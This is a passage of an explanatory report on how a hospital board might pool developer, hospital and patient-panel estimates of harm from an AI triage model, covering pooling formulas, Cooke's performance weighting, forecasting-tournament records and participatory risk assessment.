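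If people share information, the right answer can even be closer to 50% than the average is. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) imagine two experts estimating whether a borrower will default. Each has seen what happened to two other borrowers, and before that both would have said 50%. One has seen two defaults and says 75%. The other has seen one default and one repayment and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 67%. But if they both saw the same borrower default, there were only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. A board that heard only the two percentages could not tell whether to move the average up or down.

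For rare harms, extremising towards zero can be a serious mistake. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that a forecast is extreme if it is far from the base rate (how often the event usually happens), rather than far from 50%. In their example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast there reflects strong evidence of rain. Raising its odds to the power 1.5 would lower the forecast to 35%, when the evidence supports increasing it.

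The triage model raises the same difficulty. Suppose injuries of this kind occur at 1% of similar hospitals in a year. The pooled 4.9% would then suggest that this hospital is more dangerous than most. The board could apply the exponent to the distance from the base rate by dividing the pooled odds by the base-rate odds, raising the result to the power 1.5 and multiplying by the base-rate odds. It would then get 10.3% instead of 1.1%, and would reject the model instead of readily approving it.

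The formula that Dietrich and List recommend for entirely separate evidence depends even more on the base rate. It multiplies the base-rate odds by the factor by which each party's evidence has shifted them. With a base rate of 1%, the developer's 1% leaves the odds unchanged, while the hospital's evidence multiplies them by about 5 and the panel's by about 25, so the combined estimate is 57%. With a base rate of 5%, the same three estimates give 4.6%, and with a base rate of 50%, they give 0.013%. The three parties' evidence surely overlaps, so the board shouldn't use any of these figures, but the differences between them show that the three percentages alone give the board little information.

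The hospital would also have to choose an exponent. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their own formulas to more than a million home loans and about 73,000 used cars, all with known outcomes, and the forecasts came from statistical and machine-learning models rather than people. The hospital has three estimates and no outcomes, so its exponent would be a guess. If it extremised a low estimate of harm, that guess would make the model look safer.

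### Zeros and colleagues

If one party says 0%, the logarithmic pool is also 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The only exception is when another party says 100%, which leaves the formula undefined. Dietrich and List therefore require every estimate to give each outcome a probability above zero. The linear pool has neither problem, and would fall only from 8.7% to 8.3% if the developer said 0% instead of 1%.

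The board could replace any zero with a small number, but the result would depend on the number it chose. Treating the developer's zero as 0.1% gives a logarithmic pool of 2.3%, and treating it as 0.01% gives 1.1%. The board would do better to send the estimate back and ask whether the developer means that no hospital in 10,000 would have such an injury.

A party can also gain influence by sending more people. Suppose the developer sends three engineers who work from the same tests and each say 1%, while the hospital and the panel still give one estimate each. The board learns almost nothing new from the extra estimates, but if all five estimates get equal weight, the linear pool falls from 8.7% to 5.6%, just below the limit. The logarithmic pool falls to 2.6% and the median to 1%.

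Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Lichtendahl and colleagues' model makes it possible to put a figure on this. If a single judge has a weight of 1, then k equally good judges have a total weight of:

k / ((k − 1)ρ + 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between their information, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all know the same things. With a correlation of 0.8, the three engineers together count as about 1.15 judges. Even a thousand such engineers would count as less than 1.25 judges.

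The board is unlikely to know the correlation, but it can combine the engineers' answers into one estimate before pooling it with the others. It should also check whether one party's estimate depends on another's, for example if a hospital only added a margin to the developer's figure.

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) favors combining the evidence rather than the probabilities. In its example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both estimate a 30% chance of heads, but Ahmed has ten times as much evidence, and an average of their estimates doesn't reflect this. If they watched different tosses, together they have seen 33 heads in 110. If they watched some of the same tosses, they need to count the shared ones only once.

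In the hospital example, suppose the developer's 1% comes from one injury in a year at 100 hospitals, and the panel's 20% from two injuries at ten others. Together they know of three injuries at 110 hospitals, or 2.7%, far below the 10.5% average of their estimates. If the panel's ten hospitals were among the developer's hundred, the board would know that either the developer had missed an injury or the panel had counted one too many. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people can't always say what evidence lies behind their estimates, in which case their method can only help to judge whether a pooled figure is reasonable.

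### Reporting the spread

A pooled figure doesn't show how much the parties disagree. The linear pool would also be 8.7% if all three parties had said 8.7%, and the board would then have good reason to turn the model down or ask for changes. Because the estimates run from 1% to 20%, the board has more reason to find out who is right, for example by testing how often nurses overrule a dangerous score.

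If each person gives a range as well as a best guess, the linear pool can preserve some of the disagreement. The security model in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) turns each expert's answers about how well a safeguard works into a curve, then averages the curves, so two camps of experts can still appear as two peaks. To produce a single number, the model uses the lowest of four averages, to be cautious until there are data. For the probability of a harm, the cautious choice is the highest average. Among the hospital's equally weighted pools and the median, the highest is the linear pool's 8.7%, well below the maximum of 20%.

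The board could also keep the whole range. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, treats ranges like this, called imprecise probabilities, as an alternative to a single number. But a range of 1% to 20% includes the 6% limit, so the board would still need a rule for deciding. If it deployed only when the entire range was below the limit, it would in effect be using the maximum.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a more gradual approach, based on risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's ladder of methods. These range from identifying only the worst case to presenting a family of curves that show how likely each level of harm is and how confident analysts are in those estimates. A hospital is unlikely to need the full set of curves for one triage model, but it can easily print the three original estimates beside the pooled one.

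The board should choose its main formula and weights before it sees the estimates, so that nobody can pick them to get the answer they want. Its record of the decision could then give the linear pool (8.7%), the logarithmic pool (4.9%), the limit (6%) and each party's estimate. The record should name the parties' roles, because a range of 1% to 20% alone would not show that the lowest estimate came from the company selling the model and the highest from the people the model might injure.

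## Should people with a better record count for more?

The hospital board could give more weight to people who have estimated similar things well before. Where researchers can check the answers, this weighting usually produces narrower ranges with little loss of accuracy. But the best-tested method needs questions with known answers, and few such questions exist about harm from AI. In the largest tournament on existential risks, a good short-term record was also little help in identifying who was right about rare and distant harms.

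### How the classical model sets weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model in the 1980s. Scientists and engineers have since used it on questions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Organisers ask experts the questions they need answered. They also ask seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*).

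For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. A seed question for the hospital might be how many of last week's 600 arrivals waited over four hours. A nurse who answers 60, 100 and 160 is 90% sure that the number lies between 60 and 160.

The three values create four intervals, and the true values should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. An expert's statistical accuracy score is a p-value. It is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would, by luck, get results at least this far from the expected pattern. A score near 0 therefore indicates a poor match. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the test statistic for n seed questions:

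2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the expected share of true values in interval i, and sᵢ is the actual share. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds this statistic.

Suppose the board asks all three parties ten seed questions. The hospital's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives a statistic of 0.89 and an accuracy score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. The developer's counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, which give a statistic of 6.22 and a score of 0.10. The patient panel's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and its score is only 0.002.

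The test also penalises errors that mostly go in one direction. If the ten true values fell 0, 1, 8 and 1 across the four intervals, nine would lie within the expert's ranges, but nine would also lie above the middle estimates, and the score would be about 0.06.

Anyone could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The organisers choose an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers and measure how much more concentrated each expert's probabilities are than an even spread across it:

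information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the fraction of the interval covered by the i-th of the expert's four sections. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Answers of 40, 50 and 60 span half that range and score about twice as much, 1.15.

The organisers multiply each expert's accuracy score by their average information score across the questions. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to the result. The table assumes that the developer gave the narrower ranges and that the cut-off is 0.05.

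| Party | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Developer | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Patient panel | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0% |

With these weights, the linear pool of the original estimates is 4.2%, below the board's 6% limit, whereas the equally weighted pool was 8.7%. The cut-off makes little difference here, because the panel's weight would be under 0.2% even without it. Accuracy scores also vary far more than information scores in real panels, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges.

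The choice of cut-off can matter more in other cases. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three options: a fixed level such as 0.05, a level low enough to include everyone, or whichever level gives the pool its best score on the seed questions. The last option often gives weight to only one or two experts.

Ten questions can reveal only large differences in skill. The chi-square calculation is approximate with so few questions, and an exact calculation shows that someone with perfectly accurate probabilities would do as badly as the developer about 6% of the time. The hospital's fourfold advantage in weight could therefore be partly due to luck.

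### Do the weights improve the answers?

Experts are often poor judges of their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 studies had accuracy scores above 0.05, and that about a third scored below 0.0001. Asking experts to rate each other doesn't solve the problem, because in studies that Colson and Cooke review, these ratings matched experience and publications but not performance.

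One of the 33 studies estimated the damage from invasive species that ships had brought into the US Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about figures for 2006 that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed. Two experts received all the weight. Their pool scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted pool. The equally weighted pool's ranges were also 34% wider on average. The two pools gave similar middle estimates of the damage, so the weights mainly changed the stated uncertainty.

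*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Using the same questions for both favours performance weights. But the organisers need good answers to other questions, and they seldom learn how accurate those answers were. The quantities that the experts were hired to estimate were later observed in only two of 45 earlier studies.

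Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) argued that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly. Suppose one person says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the tester removes one tail, the first person gets four times as much weight as the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32%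 chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Cooke instead split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 such tests.

Later tests also favoured performance weights. Colson and Cooke used about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. On the held-out questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so both did well. Performance weights did better overall because their ranges were narrower.

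Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed only by luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating 1,000 artificial panels for every real one. If luck were the only cause, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20. They estimated, however, that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

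Even so, the weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using different selections of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight for at least one selection, and seven of those eight received no weight for some selections and all of it for others. The tests therefore support the method more strongly than any particular set of weights.

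Experts can also make the same mistake. In the same study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. When nearly everyone underestimates the same quantity, no choice of weights will correct the error.

Cooke has co-written most of this evidence on his own method. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tested his method on estimates about Australia's Great Barrier Reef that experts had made using the IDEA protocol. They found that performance weights could improve the results, but concluded that there was no guarantee of this in advance. They point out that an equally weighted group of five to 12 people usually does well and doesn't require anyone to write seed questions.

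### Scores that reward honesty

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 if they say 20%, but 0.1825 if they say 5%.

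The classical model is strictly proper only over a long series of questions, and only with its cut-off. Cooke defends this because rules that score each question separately can reward people whose probabilities are wrong. In an example from Nane and Cooke, two forecasters each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, ranging from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it rains on only 1% of the days with a forecast below 50%, and on 99% of the others. The second forecaster's Brier score is about half the first's (lower is better), even though it rains on only 1% of the days when they forecast a 45% chance.

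Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might sensibly prefer the second forecaster, who separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. But the hospital board compares a stated risk with a fixed 6% limit, so it needs events given a 5% risk to happen about 5% of the time.

### The record on AI

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons, biological threats and the chance of human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts.

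Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The pooled median forecast was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such a test also favours people who always dismiss disasters, because their record will be excellent until one occurs.

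Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
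| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but these tests largely measure the same trend, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated questions would. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

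*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. His own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but those of superforecasters were still too low.

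A group may not always err in the same direction. By 2026, superforecasters on the institute's LEAP panel expected faster progress on long software tasks than experts did. A board that had adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts to offset their past caution might have overcorrected.

### Rare and distant harms

Short-term accuracy has so far not shown the tournament's organisers whose long-term forecasts to trust, although they hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the largest risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

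This result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for distant risks, because the participants were a select group and 38 questions may be too few to separate the best forecasters from the good ones. More questions will have answers in 2030. For now, the board could not use the tournament to decide whether to believe a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or one who puts it at 20%.

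Organisers also can't easily reward accuracy on questions about extinction or the distant future. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament offered accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030. A prize for being right about 2100 would come too late for the forecasters, and no one would be alive to pay a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

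Tournament questions are also more precise than the questions people face in real decisions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that organisers define tournament questions tightly so that everyone can agree on the answer. A hospital board has to work out which harms to ask about, and skill at answering clear questions may not help it notice that it has left one out.

### Seed questions for a hospital

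Judgments about the triage model are easier to check than judgments about extinction, because the model's errors could appear within weeks. But injuries would still be rare, and the board would need about ten seed questions that test relevant knowledge. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores don't predict performance in the experts' own field.

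The board could ask how many of the next 500 arrivals the model will rank as non-urgent even though they need intensive care within a day. It could also ask how many of 50 staged errors the nurses will catch, or how many patients will leave the waiting room untreated. Each party would have an advantage on the questions closest to its own experience.

Seed questions that covered only error rates would favour the developer, especially if it had already run similar tests in private. Its good results would partly reflect its access to data, which is a fair reason to trust its estimate of the error rate. But they wouldn't show that the developer understands what happens after the system gives a wrong score. New data from the hospital's own patients would make a fairer test than old records that the developer may have seen.

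Affected people may also score badly because they have never had to express uncertainty as 5%, 50% and 95% values. In the worked example, the panel lost all its weight because its ranges missed six of the ten true values. Its members could still be right that patients who speak little English describe their pain poorly and wait too long. The board could train all the parties on practice questions first, and include seed questions about the local harms that patients know best. It should also read the reasons of anyone who receives no weight, because a low score for stating probabilities doesn't mean that a report of a specific danger is wrong.

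The weights should apply only to estimates of likelihood, not to how much risk is acceptable, which is a matter of values.

### When the decision matters more than the score

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if people care mainly about their scores. With the Brier score, misreporting worsens someone's expected score by the square of the difference between what they say and what they believe. Suppose the developer believes the risk is 5% but tells the board 1%. Its expected score worsens by 0.04², or 0.0016. If the board paid a bonus that fell by $10,000 for each full point of the score, the lie would cost the developer $16 on average, while a hospital contract could easily be worth thousands of times more.

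Patients can have a stake too. A panel member who believes that the risk is 10% but says 20% to get the model stopped would lose $100 on average under the same scheme. The seed questions don't prevent either kind of misreporting. Someone could answer all ten honestly, earn a high weight, and then distort the one answer that affects the decision.

The patient might not even lose the $100. If the board rejects the model because of the 20% estimate, the model can't injure anyone at the hospital, and nobody will find out whether the estimate was too high. If a low estimate leads to deployment, what happens afterward is at least a weak test of it.

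The parties' records can be distorted when only some systems are deployed. Suppose a board considers ten systems, the patient panel gives each a 20% risk, and the board deploys only the three that did best in trials. Those three are probably safer than the other seven, so the panel will look more pessimistic than it would have if the board had deployed all ten. Weights based on that record would reduce the panel's influence over the next decision, even if 20% was the correct average for all ten.

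The board could test some of the rejected estimates by following hospitals that chose to deploy the same model. It could also run the model silently for a few months, ranking every arrival but hiding the scores from nurses. The board could then count dangerous rankings without exposing patients to them. But a silent trial would not show how nurses respond to the scores, so it could not settle whether patients are right to doubt that a busy nurse would overrule a wrong score.

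## What do affected people add to a risk assessment?

A pooling formula can combine only the estimates people have given for harms they were asked about. Before that step, affected people can supply facts that developers and deployers lack, identify harms nobody else has listed, and say how much each harm matters. An assessment in which they help define, estimate or weigh the risks is called a participatory risk assessment.

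Any of these contributions could change the hospital board's decision. Suppose the hospital expects the triage model to rank 20 patients a year dangerously low, and thinks each error has a 1 in 400 chance of causing a serious injury. The chance of at least one serious injury in a year is then 4.9%, below the board's 6% limit. The patient panel says that people who speak little English seldom tell a nurse when they feel worse. If five of the 20 errors involve such patients, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of serious injury, the yearly risk rises to 8.4%. The hospital can check the panel's claim against its own records.

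The panel might also name a harm that the board's question leaves out, such as patients going home untreated because they no longer trust the queue. Or it might weigh the same harms differently. Suppose the model would reduce serious injuries across the department from ten a year to eight, but increase them from one to three among patients who speak little English. People can accept all four figures and still disagree about whether this is an improvement.

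### What the sheep farmers knew

In 1986 the Chernobyl nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive caesium across Europe, and thunderstorms washed some of it onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used interviews with hill sheep farmers there to explain why they lost faith in government scientists.

The scientists at first expected no effects. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and the scientists predicted that the ban would last three weeks. Nisbet (2026) explains this prediction in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Samples of Cumbrian lamb had reached 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000 for meat. Lambs lose half their caesium about every 12 days, so after three weeks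 without new contamination the level would fall to about 450.

But the prediction relied on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium. Plants could still absorb it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the lambs kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

The farmers knew about sheep, grazing and the land. When officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, the farmers knew there was so little that the flocks would strip it within days. They did not supply the missing soil chemistry. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known about it and had warned the government.

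The scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots and measuring the sheep inside. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which normally roam over open land, would lose condition in an enclosure, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Farmers who helped with the monitoring also saw how uncertain the measurements were, though the official statements they heard had expressed no such uncertainty. One recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the monitor tested them again.

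This suggests that the hospital should ask different people about different parts of the risk. Another engineer is more likely than a patient to find a mistake in the triage model's code, but nurses and patients are more likely to know that a proposed safeguard, such as checking everyone in the waiting room every half hour, is impossible on a busy night.

The restrictions originally covered more than 4 million sheep in the UK, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012. According to Nisbet, the farmers gradually began to work with local officials and independent scientists, helping to take measurements and discussing the results. The farmers came to trust many of these people, though not the central government.

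Cooperation did not quickly solve the problem, however. A 1997 dialogue considered several alternatives to the restrictions, including improved pasture and a treatment to reduce how much caesium the sheep absorbed. Farmers or other participants rejected many of these alternatives, in some cases because they might harm the landscape or the image of hill lamb as a natural product, and the restrictions stayed in place.

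Progress came after regulators began estimating the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb, rather than checking whether each sheep was below the limit. The estimated dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. Farmers had kept asking how long the restrictions would last, but specialists developed the new way to measure the risk. Some Welsh farmers still worried that lifting the controls would damage their lamb's reputation, a harm that a dose estimate doesn't include.

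### Analysis and deliberation

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, describes a process that combines the knowledge of specialists and affected people by alternating between analysis and deliberation. In analysis, specialists use systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, specialists, officials and affected people discuss which questions to ask, which assumptions to make and what the answers mean. If an analysis produces a surprising result, the group can change its original question.

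For the triage model, patients and nurses would first help the board decide which harms to study. Analysts would then test the model, perhaps in a silent trial. The group would examine the results and might object that the trial included too few night shifts. In that case, the analysts would collect more data and the group would revisit its conclusions. After deployment, new evidence could start another round.

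The National Academies argue that experts can get the science right without getting "the right science". In East Liverpool, Ohio, repeated studies of a hazardous waste incinerator failed to reassure many residents, and test burns designed to reduce uncertainty increased the controversy. Residents worried about accidents when the plant started up or shut down and when trucks carried the waste. Analysts eventually studied these risks, but they never addressed other concerns, including whether an incinerator would encourage companies to produce more waste.

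Some residents also feared that building and testing the plant would cost so much that the government could not refuse it, whatever the tests found. A hospital could create the same suspicion if it signed a five-year contract for a model before inviting patients to discuss it.

A harm may be missing from an assessment because it is hard to measure. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the record of a National Academies workshop, includes an example from Alex Givens of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When campaigners asked why it didn't cover disability, officials replied that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An assessor who had worked with disabled applicants to list the harms could at least have recorded that gap.

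Analysis also can't determine how to weigh harms. The National Academies compare a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person with a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer to spread the risk.

The National Academies recommend presuming that affected people will take part at each step, so that anyone who wants to exclude them has to justify it. Some decisions need less elaborate participation than others, and a routine procedure is often enough. The Academies also accept that representatives can speak for a larger group.

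The evidence that participation helps is encouraging but limited. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody carefully evaluated many of their examples and that success had no clear definition. A later review, the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when organisers do it well. This result comes from US environmental policy, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

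### Arnstein's ladder

Organisations use "participation" to describe anything from handing out a leaflet to giving people a veto. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight levels of participation by how much power citizens have. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, only try to win people over or change their attitudes. Arnstein considered the next three, informing, consultation and placation, to be tokenism because officials still decide whether to act on what they hear. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

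A hospital informs patients if it puts up a poster about the triage model. It consults them if it runs a survey whose results the board is free to ignore. It shares power if patients' representatives can vote on the purchase, or if the board can't buy the model without their agreement.

A higher level of participation doesn't always produce better information. The Cumbrian farmers could have explained the problem with the fences in one conversation, but because they had no power over the experiment, the scientists could ignore them. Consultation may be enough to collect facts if the organisers want to hear them. People with little power have more reason to worry about who chooses the questions and weighs the harms.

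### Public input on AI

The best-documented early attempt to have the public rank AI risks is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The non-profit recruited 1,000 Americans to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. For two weeks in June 2023, participants compared pairs of statements about what mattered most to them in making AI safe, and could add their own.

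The final list had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Participants wrote all five of the most popular statements. The top one was that people should understand AI fully and should not rely on something they don't understand. It scored 67, based on how often people preferred it to other statements. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about particular risks, and the least popular statement was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

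The participants' success shows that the organisers' list had missed concerns, or at least popular ways of expressing them. But the organisers did not ask how likely any harm was, and the results can't show whether the public would accept a particular system. One participant, who was visually impaired and relied heavily on AI, still worried about whether companies would develop it responsibly. Someone like her could tell an assessor what people would lose if a system were withheld, as well as the risks of using it.

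OpenAI had agreed in advance to join a discussion and to consider and respond to the results. Six participants attended and described how relying on AI might weaken people's ability to think for themselves. One said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". Their comments added detail to the rankings, but the organisers had chosen the six from the first volunteers to reply, so they did not represent the other 994 participants.

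The organisers also decided which statements participants could vote on. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. Excluding such statements made sense for a project meant to design tests for language models, but it meant the project could not measure opposition to building them. The project counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though the organisers also promised participants a reply.

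The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has since issued a method for including affected people in assessments of individual systems. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts:

1. Analyse the system's context and identify who might be affected.
2. Engage stakeholders to learn more about those people, and to check the likely harms and proposed safeguards.
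3. Assess the probability of each harm and its severity, which depends on how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it.
4. Plan how to prevent or remedy the harms, and review the plan as circumstances change.

The original proposal for the method divided the second part into five steps. The assessors identify the stakeholders, reflect on how their own backgrounds might affect their judgment, set an objective for the engagement, choose a format such as interviews or a workshop, and revisit their assessment and report the results.

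HUDERIA could help the hospital find harms that its first list omitted. Assessors also consider whether a harm can be reversed, which a single probability of "serious injury" does not show. But in HUDERIA's usual order, assessors consider whether AI is a suitable solution before they consult stakeholders. The National Academies would involve affected people in that earlier question. HUDERIA is not legally binding, and organisations may change the order or use only parts of it, so a hospital could follow some of it while giving patients little influence.

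### What AI developers do

AI developers rarely involve the wider public, even when they expect to affect it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared published guidance with what people in the industry reported doing. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, such as governments, international bodies and campaign groups, excluding companies' own guidance. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

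Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to share decision-making power more fairly, and 22 recommended it as a way to anticipate risks. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% of the practitioners chose understanding stakeholders' needs, 48% chose making the system easier to use, and only 11% chose giving agency to the people it affects.

The table shows how many practitioners thought their system affected two groups and how many involved them.

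| Group | System affects them | Developers involve them |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who are not users | 32% | 11% |

In a survey with 130 respondents, practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group they expected to affect. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference, but the survey found no sign that developers choose whom to involve mainly by who might be harmed.

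Developers also tend to consult people late in a project. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which usually happen after the system's purpose is settled. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected people to choose a system's objective. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

Kallina and colleagues recruited most of the survey participants through an online research platform and the rest through social media, so the percentages may not apply to the whole industry. The interviewees volunteered for further research on the subject and may have cared more about participation than their colleagues did. If so, typical practice could be even further from the guidance. Academic projects have a similar weakness. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles in which most projects involved stakeholders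 without letting them influence the main objectives.

### Participation-washing

Critics call involvement "participation-washing" when it makes a project look democratic without giving participants real influence. Mona Sloane and colleagues made this charge against the AI field in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and warned that companies can exploit participants' unpaid work. A hospital would deserve the criticism if it held three patient workshops, changed nothing, and advertised the triage model as "designed with patients".

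Holding many workshops does not show that an organisation acted on what it heard. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), in *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect*, recommends that organisations explain how feedback changed a product and what they will do next. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* highlights a related point from a 2008 review, that agencies should commit in advance to using what they hear to inform their actions.

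The hospital could make it easy to check whether the workshops changed anything. Before the first workshop, the board would publish its provisional decision, the harms it plans to measure and which parts of the plan are still open. Afterwards it would list each suggestion, what it did about it and why. If the first draft of the contract had no interpreters at night, patients asked for them and the final contract included them, the workshops probably made a difference.

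A board can leave a decision unchanged without having ignored patients, because the patients may have agreed with the plan or the board may have tested a claim and found it wrong. But a hospital that consults patients about ten systems and never changes anything should have to explain why.

Participants may also influence small choices but not important ones. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University observed that frontline workers and community members seldom get to help decide how to measure an AI system's success. A patient who can change the colour of a warning screen but not the definition of a dangerous error has little influence over the risk assessment.

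### Can language models stand in for affected people?

Asking a language model to imagine affected people is much cheaper than finding real ones. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tested a system that does this for three uses of AI: deciding whether someone needs surgery, driving a car and blocking suspicious bank transactions.

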